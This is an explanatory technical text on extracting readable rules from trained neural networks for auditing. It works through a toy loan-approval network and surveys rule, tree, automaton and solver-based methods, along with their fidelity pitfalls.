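In the loan network, h1 is on when I + D exceeds 1. Income alone contributes 1, which is not enough, and the same goes for having no debt. Together they contribute 2, so h1 means "income and no debt". The unit h2 is on when P − 2I exceeds 0. District A contributes 1, which is enough by itself, but income subtracts 2 and cancels it. So h2 means "district A and not enough income". The network approves when h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5, and each unit has the value 1 when it is on, so either is enough. Putting the two conditions into "h1 or h2" gives the complete rule:

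approve if (income and no debt) or (district A and not enough income)

The rule matches all eight rows of the table, and an auditor with the weights can derive it without submitting any applications. It also explains the approval of applicant 111, which came through h1. The address did not help switch on either unit.

But even an exact rule can leave out a reason. Any applicant with no debt and an address in district A gets the loan, because they satisfy one half of the rule if they have enough income and the other half if they don't. "No debt and district A" is therefore also enough to guarantee the approval of 111, but the rule doesn't include that combination.

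The on/off reading works here because both hidden units take only the values 0 and 1 for the eight applicants. If the weight on district A were 0.4 instead of 1, h2 would still be on for applicant 001, but its value would be 0.4 and the score would be −0.1. The network would refuse the loan, while a rule that treated "on" as 1 would predict approval. ReLU units can take any value from 0 upwards, so treating them as on/off is riskier than it was for the units common in the early 1990s, whose outputs always lay between 0 and 1.

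*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) compares two ways to automate the search. The subset method looks for sets of positive weights that together exceed a unit's threshold, and then for the negative weights that could cancel each set. The number of possible sets doubles with every incoming link, so the method soon becomes difficult to use on wide layers. If a unit has 20 links of equal weight and any ten of them switch it on, an exact description needs 184,756 if-then rules.

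A single M-of-N rule, "at least 10 of these 20 conditions", replaces all of them. When M equals N, such a rule is an ordinary "and", and when M is 1, it is an "or". Towell and Shavlik's MofN algorithm finds these rules in six steps:

1. Group the links into a unit by similar weight.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that make no difference to whether the unit is on.
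4. Retrain the biases, with the weights held fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. Where possible, simplify this into M-of-N rules without weights.

For example, a unit might have three links of weight 6.1 and four of weight 1.1. One large weight and all four small ones add up to 10.5, while two large weights add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these totals, the small links never change the result and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3". Sometimes both groups matter. If four conditions have weight 5.1 each, three others have weight 3.5 each and the threshold is 10, the unit is on when two of the four hold, when one of the four and two of the three hold, or when all three of the others hold.

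Steps 3 and 4 should worry an auditor. Step 3 removes some groups because they never change a unit's response to a *training* example. If every applicant in a bank's past data had enough income, a weight that matters only for applicants without enough income could disappear from the rules. Step 4 changes the network, so the final rules describe an altered copy of the model.

Towell and Shavlik tried both methods on a network of about 3,000 links that recognises promoters, the stretches of DNA that start the reading of a gene. The subset method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions, even with a cap on the number of rules kept per unit. Before the final simplification, MofN produced fewer rules than the 14 handwritten ones used to build the network. Building the network from rules made extraction easier because the hidden units started out with names and meanings, which Towell and Shavlik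 assumed would survive training. In an ordinary network, nobody knows what a hidden unit stands for until a rule has been extracted for it.

That replacement makes rule sets grow quickly with depth. Suppose a rule for the output has three conditions, each about a hidden unit, and each hidden unit has four rules with three conditions apiece. Substituting them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with nine conditions each. With one more layer of the same kind, each of the 64 becomes 4⁹ rules, for a total of more than 16 million. Many would be duplicates or contradict themselves, but the count shows why *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* calls it impractical to explain a network from input to output this way unless every layer's rules are extremely simple.

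When the extracted rules are shorter and approximate, errors in one layer's rules carry over into the next and compound, as Odense (2019) points out in *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks*. He searched for M-of-N rules at each layer of several deep networks, with a setting that penalised complicated ones. In general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. An auditor can use such rules to see how the network combines its last set of hidden features, but the features have no names. Odense therefore used saliency methods to picture what each one responds to, which again requires choosing a question and a baseline.

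### Querying the network

An auditor without access to a network's weights can extract rules from its outputs. Craven and Shavlik's mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* does this with TREPAN, a program that grows a decision tree. A decision tree is a set of questions about the input, in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Ordinary tree-growing programs learn from a fixed set of examples, so they have only a few left for each of the lower branches. TREPAN can always generate more inputs and use the network to classify them.

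The program first replaces the true labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick the branch with the most to gain in fidelity, the share of inputs on which the tree and the network agree.
2. Make up inputs that fit all the answers on the way to that branch. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, each choice of question drew on at least 1,000 examples, real and generated.
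3. Find the yes/no question that best separates the network's classes, and try to improve it by adding conditions to form an M-of-N question.
4. Turn a new branch into a final decision if nearly all inputs that reach it very probably get the same answer.

TREPAN stops when no branches are left to split or the tree reaches a size limit. It makes no assumptions about the network's design or training, so it would work on any other opaque classifier.

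The rule for picking a branch favours common cases. Its priority is

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the branch. A branch with 40% of applicants and 90% agreement scores 0.04. One with 5% of applicants and only 50% agreement scores 0.025, so it has to wait. If the tree hits its size limit first, the group that the tree describes worst stays that way. An auditor who cares about a small minority of applicants should check fidelity for that group separately.

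TREPAN makes up inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, subject only to the answers already fixed along the branch. Like saliency methods that remove inputs, this can produce descriptions of people who could not exist, and the tree may use some of its questions to classify them.

The resulting trees are short. On the task of recognising protein-coding stretches of DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5, a standard program that learned directly from the data. But Craven and Shavlik had capped TREPAN's trees at 15 questions, so their short length is not evidence that the network itself follows a simple rule.

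The loan network shows how much the order of questions can affect the size of the extracted tree. The network approves half of the applicants with enough income and half of those without, so asking about income first does not separate approvals from refusals. A program that picks the best single question at each step therefore starts with debt or district, and its tree needs five questions to reproduce all eight decisions. A tree that starts with income needs only three, because it then asks about debt for applicants with enough income and about district for the rest. Both trees have perfect fidelity, but the larger one makes it much harder to see that district matters only for applicants without enough income.

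### Learning rules over hidden units

Hidden units often do part of the classification already. A decision tree that uses h1 and h2 can classify a loan application with just two tests, checking whether h1 is above 0 and, if not, whether h2 is. Methods that use this idea run a sample of inputs through the network, record the hidden values and learn rules such as "if unit 5 is above 0.3 and unit 7 is at most 0.1, approve". They then treat each threshold condition as a yes/no label and learn rules that predict it from the layer below, repeating this until the rules mention only inputs. The units do not have to be fully on or off, because these methods find suitable thresholds in the data.

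*xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules from a small network that learned XOR, meaning it answers yes when exactly one of its two yes/no inputs is true. One unit in the network's last hidden layer takes the values −0.44 and −0.37 when the answer is no, and −0.23 and 0.52 when it is yes. A single threshold at about −0.37 therefore separates the answers, and the layer's other unit never appears in the rules. Trieu and Son suggest using such results to remove unneeded units. But a unit's absence from the rules gives an auditor little evidence that the network ignores it, because the rule learner stops as soon as one unit separates the examples, while the network may rely on both.

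Trieu and Son leave the rules in layers, which avoids the explosion from substitution, but a reader has to follow a chain of conditions about unnamed units. Another drawback is that their algorithm, as written, learns the top layer of rules from the labels in the training data, not from the network's outputs. Where the network makes a mistake, the rule learner is trained on the correct answer, so the rules may fail to show the errors that an auditor is looking for.

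Two earlier programs, DeepRED and REM-D, turn rules over hidden units into rules over inputs by replacing each condition separately, so the alternatives multiply. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed ECLAIRE to avoid this. It treats a rule's whole "if" part as one label and learns rules that predict this label directly from the inputs. If two rules over hidden units turn into 10 and 15 rules over inputs, the total is 25. ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer, pools the resulting rules, and classifies each new case by a vote among them. Its running time still grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

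Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the three programs on a version of XOR in which each example has ten numbers between 0 and 1. The answer depends only on whether exactly one of the first two numbers rounds to 1, which four short rules can express. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers on 1,000 examples, in five rounds, each with a different split of the data.

| Program | Average number of rules | Standard deviation |
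|---|---|---|
| DeepRED (updated version) | 9,150 | 16,010 |
| REM-D | 3,337 | 6,281 |
| ECLAIRE | 87 | 16 |

The large spreads mean that the length of an explanation from DeepRED or REM-D depended heavily on which examples the program was given. Many of their rules also set conditions on the eight irrelevant numbers. An auditor who trusted those rules could conclude that a network relies on a feature that hardly affects it. Even ECLAIRE produced about twenty times as many rules as the task requires. On a particle-physics task with five hidden layers and 130,065 training examples, it produced about 1,485 rules.

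In the same comparison, a program that learned from the network's answers to the training examples, without generating new examples, found no rules. Neither of the two relevant numbers separates the answers by itself, just as income does not in the loan network. Examining hidden units can therefore reveal a combination of inputs that a search over single inputs misses.

### Recovering an automaton

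Recurrent networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a list of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. A finite automaton can describe what such a network does, but a fixed list of conditions on inputs cannot, because sequences can have any length. The automaton has a limited number of states and, for every state and symbol, a transition to the next state. For example, an automaton with two states, "even" and "odd", can check whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even number of 1s. It starts in "even", changes state at every 1 and stays in the same state at every 0.

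*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the simplest method for extracting rules, which records the network's state after each sequence and merges identical states. This is safe because identical states lead to identical responses to any further input. Merging states that are only similar is harder because someone has to decide which ones to treat as the same.

Omlin and Giles (1996) divided the range of each number in the network's state into equal intervals and treated each cell as one automaton state. With two intervals per number, a state of eight numbers, as in their networks, gives 256 cells, and a state of 100 numbers would give more than 10³⁰. Later researchers grouped similar states by clustering, but they still had to choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few clusters can merge states that the network treats differently.

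*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) develops the groups during the search. It builds on L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether the network accepts a given sequence, and can be answered by running the network on it. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on every sequence and, if it doesn't, requests a sequence on which they differ. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) notes that answering equivalence queries for a neural network is generally intractable.

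Weiss and colleagues therefore approximate the answer. They build a second, rough automaton from the network's own states, starting with all of them in one group, and compare it with the automaton that L* produces. When the two classify a sequence differently, the program checks which one matches the network. If the L* automaton was wrong, L* receives the sequence as a counterexample and produces a new automaton. If the rough automaton was wrong, the program splits one of its groups in two and starts the comparison again.

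Every state in the final automaton reflects a difference shown by real sequences, so the method adds no complexity of its own. But when the two automata agree, they may both be wrong about the network, and proving that they are equivalent to it would take a separate method. Some searches also ran for a long time and produced automata with more than 30,000 states, so Weiss and colleagues limited time and size and kept the last automaton proposed.

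The counterexamples are stronger evidence than the automaton. Some networks had scored 100% on both training and test data, yet the search found sequences that they misclassified. Anyone can confirm such an error by running the sequence through the network, even if the automaton is wrong elsewhere.

Researchers have since extended automaton extraction to transformers, the design behind most current language models, and to very large sets of symbols. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) describes a method for sets that can be infinite, such as all the numbers a sensor might report. The method learns an automaton from recordings of the network's runs, which suits an auditor who has logs but cannot query the network.

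### Networks built to be read

A developer can also restrict a network from the start so that anyone can read its rules off exactly. Research has moved in this direction. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that combine deep learning with symbols such as rules and logic. Extraction after training made up 29% of these studies and has levelled off, while designs that build the symbols into the network made up 45% and are growing.

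*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) describes TELL, a layer whose exact rules can be read from its weights. It takes yes/no inputs and allows no negative weights, so turning on another input can never switch an output off. Each rule lists the sets of inputs whose weights add up to more than the threshold, leaving out any set that would still exceed it with an input removed. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives an example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 and a threshold of 2.5. The first input is enough alone, and the other two are enough together, so the rule is "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)".

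TELL adds the opposite of every input so that rules can include "not". In the loan network's h2, I equals 1 minus "not I", so P − 2I is the same as P + 2·(not I) − 2. All the weights are now positive, the threshold is 2, and only "district A" and "not enough income" together exceed it. The condition is the same as before, but the developer has guaranteed in advance that the reading will be exact.

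A single TELL layer, however, cannot represent the whole loan rule. The layer adds up one contribution per input and compares the total with a threshold. To represent the rule, it would have to put applicants 110 and 001 above the threshold and applicants 101 and 010 at or below it. But each pair has one "yes" for income, one for no debt and one for district A, so the two pairs have the same combined total, and no choice of weights can put both applicants in one pair above the threshold and neither in the other. Adding a second layer solves the problem, but then the reader has to substitute rules again.

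Finding all the smallest sets can also take exponential time in the worst case, although Ragno and colleagues found it feasible in practice after training had pushed most weights towards 0. For photographs, they place TELL on top of an ordinary network that detects features such as a bird's markings. The rule describes exactly how the model combines those features, but it doesn't show an auditor what made the ordinary network detect them.

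Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, applies the idea to every unit. Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and its "and" is

x ⊗ y = max(0, x + y − 1)

This is exactly what h1 computes from income and no debt. In a Łukasiewicz network, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each unit's bias must make the unit an "and" or an "or". The loan network's h2 doesn't meet the condition on weights because one of its weights is −2. Changing that weight to −1 would make h2 a proper "district A and not income" without changing any decision.

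Training a network under these restrictions is difficult. Leandro tested three methods on six standard datasets, with ten runs each, and reports only one formula that needed no approximation. It came from an artificial puzzle and was right 97.2% of the time, but the method that found it averaged 71.4% on that puzzle. On a heart-disease dataset, the best method averaged 60.7%, no better than calling every patient in the test set healthy. Two of the methods always produce whole-number weights, but many of the resulting units match neither "and" nor "or", so the program substitutes the closest formula. Making a network readable does not always reduce accuracy this much, since Ragno and colleagues report that TELL classifies about as well as comparable readable models.

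All these guarantees depend on the developer choosing the design before training, so they do not help an auditor who receives an ordinary network that is already trained. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno et al. fit a TELL layer to the decisions of an existing network that classifies graphs, such as molecules drawn as atoms and bonds. The resulting rules describe the layer exactly but only approximate the original network.

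## How closely extracted rules match the network

Fidelity measures how often the extracted rules agree with the network, while accuracy measures how often they give the true answer. An auditor needs fidelity, because rules that correct the network's mistakes don't describe what it actually does in those cases. Some papers report only accuracy, which is a poor guide to fidelity. If a network and its rules each get 80% of yes/no cases right, they could agree on anywhere from 60% of cases (if their mistakes never overlap) to 100% (if they make the same mistakes).

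### Results on small networks

Geng, Xing and colleagues measured fidelity directly. Their method, *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), starts from the units of one hidden layer and looks for a threshold t at which each unit best separates one class from the others:

purity(t) = share of the class with the unit at or above t + share of all other inputs with the unit below t

A unit that separates the class perfectly scores 2, and one that carries no information about the class scores about 1. NeuroLogic keeps the highest-scoring units for each class and records which combinations of them are on when the input belongs to that class. A decision tree condenses these combinations into short rules, and further trees restate each unit's condition in terms of the inputs.

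Geng, Xing and colleagues compared NeuroLogic with C5.0, ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN on small networks, using five random splits of each of four datasets. C5.0 learns rules from inputs and outputs alone, while ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN also use hidden units. XOR is the ten-number puzzle on which ECLAIRE produced 87 rules. MB-ER and MB-HIST contain records of breast cancer patients with about 1,000 features each, and MAGIC contains 19,020 simulated telescope readings. The table gives the average fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

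| Dataset | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXPLAIN | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) | 90.3% (10.8) |
| MB-ER | 89.3% (21.8) | 94.7% (48.3) | 94.7% (5.9) | 92.7% (5.8) |
| MB-HIST | 89.3% (12.8) | 89.4% (30) | 89.1% (5.2) | 92.0% (3.6) |
| MAGIC | 85.4% (57.8) | 87.4% (392.2) | 91.5% (7.4) | 90.8% (6) |

NeuroLogic's rules had between 2.7 and 6.8 conditions on average, and their accuracy ranged from 84.6% to 92.8%. They were short enough to read, but their predictions differed from the network's in 7% to 10% of cases.

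The MB-HIST result is weaker than it looks because only 8.7% of these patients have the rarer of two tumour types. A single rule that predicts the common type for everyone would be right 91.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% for NeuroLogic's rules. If the network predicts the rare type about as often as it occurs, the single rule would also have a fidelity of about 91%, without describing anything about how the network tells the tumours apart.

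Extracting more rules did not reliably increase fidelity. On the MAGIC dataset, ECLAIRE reached 87.4% fidelity with 392 rules, while CGXPLAIN reached 91.5% with about seven. The length of an explanation can therefore depend more on the extraction method than on the complexity of the network.

### Images need many more rules

High fidelity is much harder to achieve for photographs. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues extracted rules from three image classifiers in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches* (2025). Each classifier received an image and another network's estimates of which class each small patch resembled. A rule for the digit 0 might require a certain pixel to be dark and one patch to have an estimated probability of at least 68% of being part of a 0.

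The program keeps adding rules until they cover every training image, and each rule must agree with the classifier on all the training images it covers, so fidelity on the training images is 100% by design. New images are a better test, but when no rule covers an image, the program uses the classifier's own answer and counts this as agreement. The last column of the table excludes those images.

| Images | Rules | Fidelity on new images | New images without a rule | Fidelity where a rule applied |
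|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,825 | 99.05% | 2.13% | 99.0% |
| Happy or other faces (FER2013) | 7,277 | 91.49% | 16.01% | 89.9% |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 22,233 | 76.55% | 24.42% | 69.0% |

The program produced 22,233 rules for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, or nearly one rule for every two images. A rule set that large is closer to a list of individual cases than to a description of how the classifier works. One of the rules for "truck" covered only seven training images, and its conditions included a patch that resembled a frog and another that resembled a ship. Each rule has only three or four conditions on average, but nobody could review them all. Boutay and colleagues ran the procedure only once per dataset, so their figures don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

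Rules can also replace part of an image classifier. In *NeSyFOLD* (2024), Padalkar, Wang and Gupta keep the network up to its last convolutional layer and replace everything after it with a logic program, whose rules depend on which of that layer's filters are active. They report that training the network to use its filters sparsely made the rule set much smaller without reducing accuracy or fidelity. A developer can thus make extraction easier before an audit. If a hospital uses the combined system, the rules are exactly how it makes the final step of each decision, but if it keeps the original network, the rules only approximate that step and their fidelity still matters.

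### When papers report accuracy instead

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, extract rules with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 100 rule sets and, over 200 generations, favours those that agree most often with the network and randomly combines and alters them. In some runs it also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units, on breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes records. They used cases with middling values for training and kept cases with extreme values for a separate test.

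Favouring short rules cut the average number of conditions from 103 to 6 for the diabetes network trained on the middle 80% of the data. The rules' accuracy on ordinary cases barely changed, from 72.0% to 72.4%, compared with 74.9% for the network. These figures measure agreement with the patients' true diagnoses, so they don't show whether the shorter rules agree with the network as often as the longer ones do.

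The breast cancer results allow a better estimate of fidelity. The network trained on the middle 80% was right about every ordinary test case, so the short rules' 94.7% accuracy on these cases is also their fidelity to the network. This is impressive for rule sets averaging 1.5 conditions. On extreme cases, however, the network was right only 75.9% of the time and the rules 92.5%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6% of these cases.

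Kodavanti and colleagues see this as a strength and suggest that the rules capture general principles where the network has fitted noise. They may well be right, and a clinic might do better to use the rules instead. But the network made the most mistakes on unusual patients, and an auditor who relied on the rules to check it would miss many of those mistakes.

Rules can be almost exactly as accurate as a network and still disagree with it on many inputs. Geng, Xing and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to a version of DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The model classified 80.59% of test tweets correctly, and rules over units in its last layer classified 80.58% correctly. With these accuracies, the rules and the model could agree on as few as 61% of tweets. They probably agree on many more, because the rules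 use units close to the model's final answer. For the same reason, the rules leave most of the model's computation unexplained. Rules over units in the first of the six layers classified only 38.92% of tweets correctly.

### Different runs can give different rules

An auditor also needs to know whether a second extraction would produce the same rules. Average fidelity over several runs does not show this, because two rule sets can have equal fidelity but different conditions.

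In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent extracted explanations are between runs of the same program. They studied networks that classify graphs such as molecules, and their rules depend on which fragments a molecule contains. They ran LogicXGNN and two older programs with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and scored how consistent the fragments were. On Mutagenicity, a dataset about whether molecules cause mutations, LogicXGNN scored 67%, GLGExplainer 40% and GraphTrail 37.5%. On BBBP, a dataset about whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier, LogicXGNN scored 60% and GraphTrail 20%. A substantial part of the explanation therefore depended on the seed, even with LogicXGNN.

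Choices made after extraction can also change the explanation. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) used a decision tree to extract 14 rules from a breast cancer network, then tried three ways of discarding the unnecessary ones.

| How they chose the rules | Rules kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing rules and testing the effect | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.92 |
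| Importance of the features in each rule, then testing | 1, 2, 3, 5, 13 | 0.90 |
| Shapley values of the rules | 3, 10, 11, 13 | 0.92 |

Only rules 3 and 13 appear in all three sets. The second procedure kept rule 5, even though it counted as harmful in the removal tests. All three sets were more accurate than the full 14 rules, which scored 0.89. But a rule that lowers accuracy might correctly reproduce one of the network's mistakes, in which case an auditor would want to keep it.

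### What 99% fidelity can hide

Suppose an extraction program gives the auditor of the loan network this rule:

approve if income and no debt

The rule predicts refusal for two kinds of applicant that the network approves, 001 and 011, who live in district A and don't have enough income. If all eight kinds of applicant were equally common, fidelity would be 75%. But if these two kinds make up only 1% of the lender's records, fidelity is 99%. The rule doesn't include district, so it misses what the auditor most needs to find, and its fidelity for these two kinds of applicant is 0%.

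Real results can be just as uneven. LogicXGNN's rules had a fidelity of 85% on BBBP, but they gave the right answer for 98% of the molecules in one class and only 48% of those in the other.

Random sampling can miss a rare group altogether. If 1% of applicants belong to the group, the chance that a random sample of n records contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% for 100 records and 5% for 300. In a sample that misses the group, the rule "income and no debt" would have a fidelity of 100%.

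Extraction programs can also lose a rare group that does appear in the data. Suppose the loan network approves 40% of applicants, 39% through h1 and 1% through h2. Both units stay off for everyone the network refuses. By NeuroLogic's measure, h1 has a purity of 39/40 + 1 = 1.975 and h2 has 1/40 + 1 = 1.025. In a layer with hundreds of units, a program that keeps the 15 purest would probably drop h2, even though h2 alone produces every approval that depends on the district.

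Fidelity also changes with the population. If the lender advertises in district A and the share of applicants like 001 and 011 rises to 20%, the rule's fidelity falls from 99% to 80%, although neither the rule nor the network has changed. A fidelity figure should therefore be reported with a description of the inputs used to measure it. Using randomly generated inputs instead of records does not fully solve the problem. When Kodavanti and colleagues used such inputs for the heart disease network trained on the middle 80%, the rules' accuracy on ordinary patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They suspect that the rules had to reproduce the network's poor answers in regions with little real data. Such rules may suit an auditor looking for strange behaviour better than one who wants to explain typical decisions.

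An auditor can find some disagreements between the rules and the network by measuring fidelity separately for each group and comparing pairs such as 010 and 011, but only in groups the auditor thinks to check. Ruling out all disagreement requires covering every possible input, either by testing each one or with a formal proof.

Perfect agreement on the available records can even support the wrong reason. Suppose they contain only applicants 000, 010, 101 and 110, of whom the network approves only the last. Two rules match every record:

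approve if income and no debt

approve if income and not district A

The first rule suggests an ordinary credit policy, while the second suggests that the lender discriminates against district A. Both have 100% fidelity, and an extraction program cannot choose between them from these records. Living in district A actually makes no difference to applicants with enough income, and it helps those without. A single extra query would disprove the second rule, because the network approves applicant 111, who has enough income and lives in district A.

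If the extracted rules matched the network on every possible input, they would show which decisions the network makes, and therefore which changes to an input would reverse them. They would still not show how the network arrives at those decisions, since different computations can produce the same outputs.

### What the hidden units mean

Many of the methods above produce rules about hidden units, such as "if unit 5 is above 0.3, approve". A reader can understand such a rule only if someone has given unit 5 a name that fits every input that activates the unit.

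High fidelity doesn't guarantee that the hidden units in a rule are named correctly. The rule "approve if h1 or h2 is on" matches the loan network perfectly. Suppose an analyst notices that everyone who switches on h2 lacks enough income, and names the unit "low income". The rule now reads "approve if the applicant has income and no debt, or has a low income". Taken literally, it would approve applicants 000 and 010, whom the network refuses. Its fidelity across the eight kinds of applicant falls from 100% to 75%, and it leaves out the district.

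Geng, Zhao and colleagues found that published methods had measured fidelity with abstract concepts but shown users example fragments instead, so they measured it again with those fragments. On BBBP, GraphTrail still scored 50%, although none of its fragments was chemically valid. Its rules described only one class and assigned every molecule that didn't match to the other. Because no real molecule matched the invalid fragments, the rules put every molecule in the other class and were right about all those that belonged there.

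For images, Boutay and colleagues describe two ways to name filters. ERIC, an earlier system, treats each filter as standing for one concept, and people name the filters by hand. NeSyFOLD allows a filter to stand for several concepts and assigns the names automatically, but someone must first mark the objects in the images, such as the beds in pictures of bedrooms. NeSyFOLD could not correctly name a filter that responds to something nobody marked, such as a watermark.

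For text, NeuroLogic hides one word at a time and checks whether a unit's condition stops being true. In DistilBERT's last layer, this linked sadness to words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression", which seems sensible. But the evidence for some units is thin. For the five purest units in that layer, all of which signal joy, hiding each listed word had switched the unit off only one to three times. The ten main words for sadness also identified sad tweets poorly, with an F1 score of 0.499. F1 combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are really sad, and 1 is perfect. A list from an existing emotion dictionary did worse, at 0.297, but the units clearly respond to more than the ten words.

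Some units may not have one accurate name. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, explain that networks often represent more concepts than they have units by spreading concepts across many units. A single unit may therefore respond to several unrelated things, and a rule about such a unit would mean different things for different inputs.

Even if most units had one main job, an auditor would still need to check the unit names in each rule. If 90% of a network's units had one main job and a rule mentioned five units chosen independently, the chance that all five did would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

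Conditions with "not" are even harder to name in networks whose units can take negative values. "Unit 5 is not above 0.3" covers both inputs that leave the unit near 0 and inputs that make it strongly negative, and the two groups may have little in common.

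## Explanations proved with a solver

An explanation with high fidelity on a sample may not match the network on other inputs. A solver, which is a program that takes a set of mathematical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist, can check this. An auditor who has the network's weights can write the whole network as such conditions and use the solver to check the explanation against every possible input, including applicants who aren't in any records. The proof applies only to that network, and retraining can invalidate it.

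### Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the formal definitions. Let v be the case to explain and κ(x) the decision for any input x. A set X of inputs is enough for the decision if

for every x: if x_i = v_i for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v)

X is a sufficient reason if this stops being true as soon as X loses any of its inputs. A set Y of inputs is enough to reverse the decision if

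for some x: x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Y is a contrastive explanation if it, too, stops working when any input is removed from it. "Smallest" here means that every input in the set is needed, so one decision can have several sufficient reasons of different sizes.

For applicant 111 in the loan network, the table of decisions is enough to find them all.

| Inputs held fixed | Applicants who share these values | Applicants refused | Enough for approval? |
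|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no debt | 110, 111 | none | yes |
| No debt, district A | 011, 111 | none | yes |
| Income, district A | 101, 111 | 101 | no |
| Income | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 100, 101 | no |
| No debt | 010, 011, 110, 111 | 010 | no |
| District A | 001, 011, 101, 111 | 101 | no |

The sufficient reasons are therefore {I, D} and {D, P}. The contrastive explanations are {D} and {I, P}. Changing only the answer about debt gives applicant 101, whom the network refuses. The network still approves if only income or only the district changes, but changing both gives applicant 010, whom it also refuses.

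The reason {D, P} reveals the role of the district, which the gradient, single removal and Integrated Gradients from 000 all scored 0. It also proves that changing only the district would change the decision for some applicant. Since {D} is not enough by itself, the network must refuse someone with no debt. That applicant is 010, and moving them to district A gives 011, who gets the loan. By the same argument, if an input appears in a sufficient reason for any model's decision, then two possible cases differ only in that input and get different decisions.

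But an input that is missing from every sufficient reason for one decision can still affect others. The approval of applicant 110 has only one sufficient reason, {I, D}, so an auditor who started from that approval would find no sign that the model uses the district.

Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations can each be computed from the other by finding minimal hitting sets. A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each. To hit both {D} and {I, P}, a set needs D and either I or P, so the minimal hitting sets are {I, D} and {D, P}, which are the sufficient reasons. In the other direction, the minimal hitting sets for {I, D} and {D, P} are {D} and {I, P}, which are the contrastive explanations. Marques-Silva notes that this duality holds for every classifier. If a set of fixed inputs included none of the inputs in a contrastive explanation, all the inputs needed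 to reverse the decision would be free to change, so the fixed inputs could not be a sufficient reason.

Marques-Silva calls an input relevant if it appears in at least one sufficient reason. All three inputs are relevant to the approval of 111, including income, which had a Shapley value of 0 with baseline 000.

### Freeing one input at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm, which Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, use as their starting point:

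1. Fix every input at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask the solver whether any values of the free inputs would change the decision.
3. If not, leave the input free. If so, fix it again.
4. Do the same for each remaining input.

One pass over the inputs is enough. An input that had to stay fixed early on must also stay fixed later, because freeing more inputs only creates more ways to change the decision.

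The auditor describes each ReLU unit to the solver as two cases. If z is the sum inside the unit, then either z is at least 0 and the output is z, or z is at most 0 and the output is 0. To test {D, P} for applicant 111, the auditor sets D and P to 1, lets I be 0 or 1, and adds the condition that the score is 0 or less. With these values, h1 is ReLU(I) and h2 is ReLU(1 − 2I), so the score is 0.5 for either value of I. No values satisfy all the conditions, which proves that {D, P} is enough. A solver can also handle many inputs in one step. With income and no debt fixed, the sum inside h2 is P − 2, which is negative for any P from 0 to 1, so h2 is off for all of them.

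The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tries to free the inputs. If it tries district A first, it frees the district, has to keep the other two inputs and returns {I, D}. If it tries income first, it returns {D, P}. Bassan and colleagues start with the inputs to which the output is least sensitive, because these are the most likely to be freed, which leads to shorter explanations. For applicant 111, the district has a slope of 0, so an ordering based on the gradient would try it first and return {I, D}, the innocent-looking reason. A lender could also choose an order that returns {I, D}, and the proof would still be correct.

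An auditor should therefore look for all the reasons, and the duality provides a way to find them. The program picks a minimal set that hits every contrastive explanation found so far, and the solver checks whether that set is enough. If it isn't, the solver's counterexample leads to a new contrastive explanation. For applicant 111, the program starts with the empty set, and a refusal such as 101 gives {D}. It then tries {D}, and the refusal of 010 gives {I, P}. The next two sets, {I, D} and {D, P}, both pass, and no other minimal hitting sets remain.

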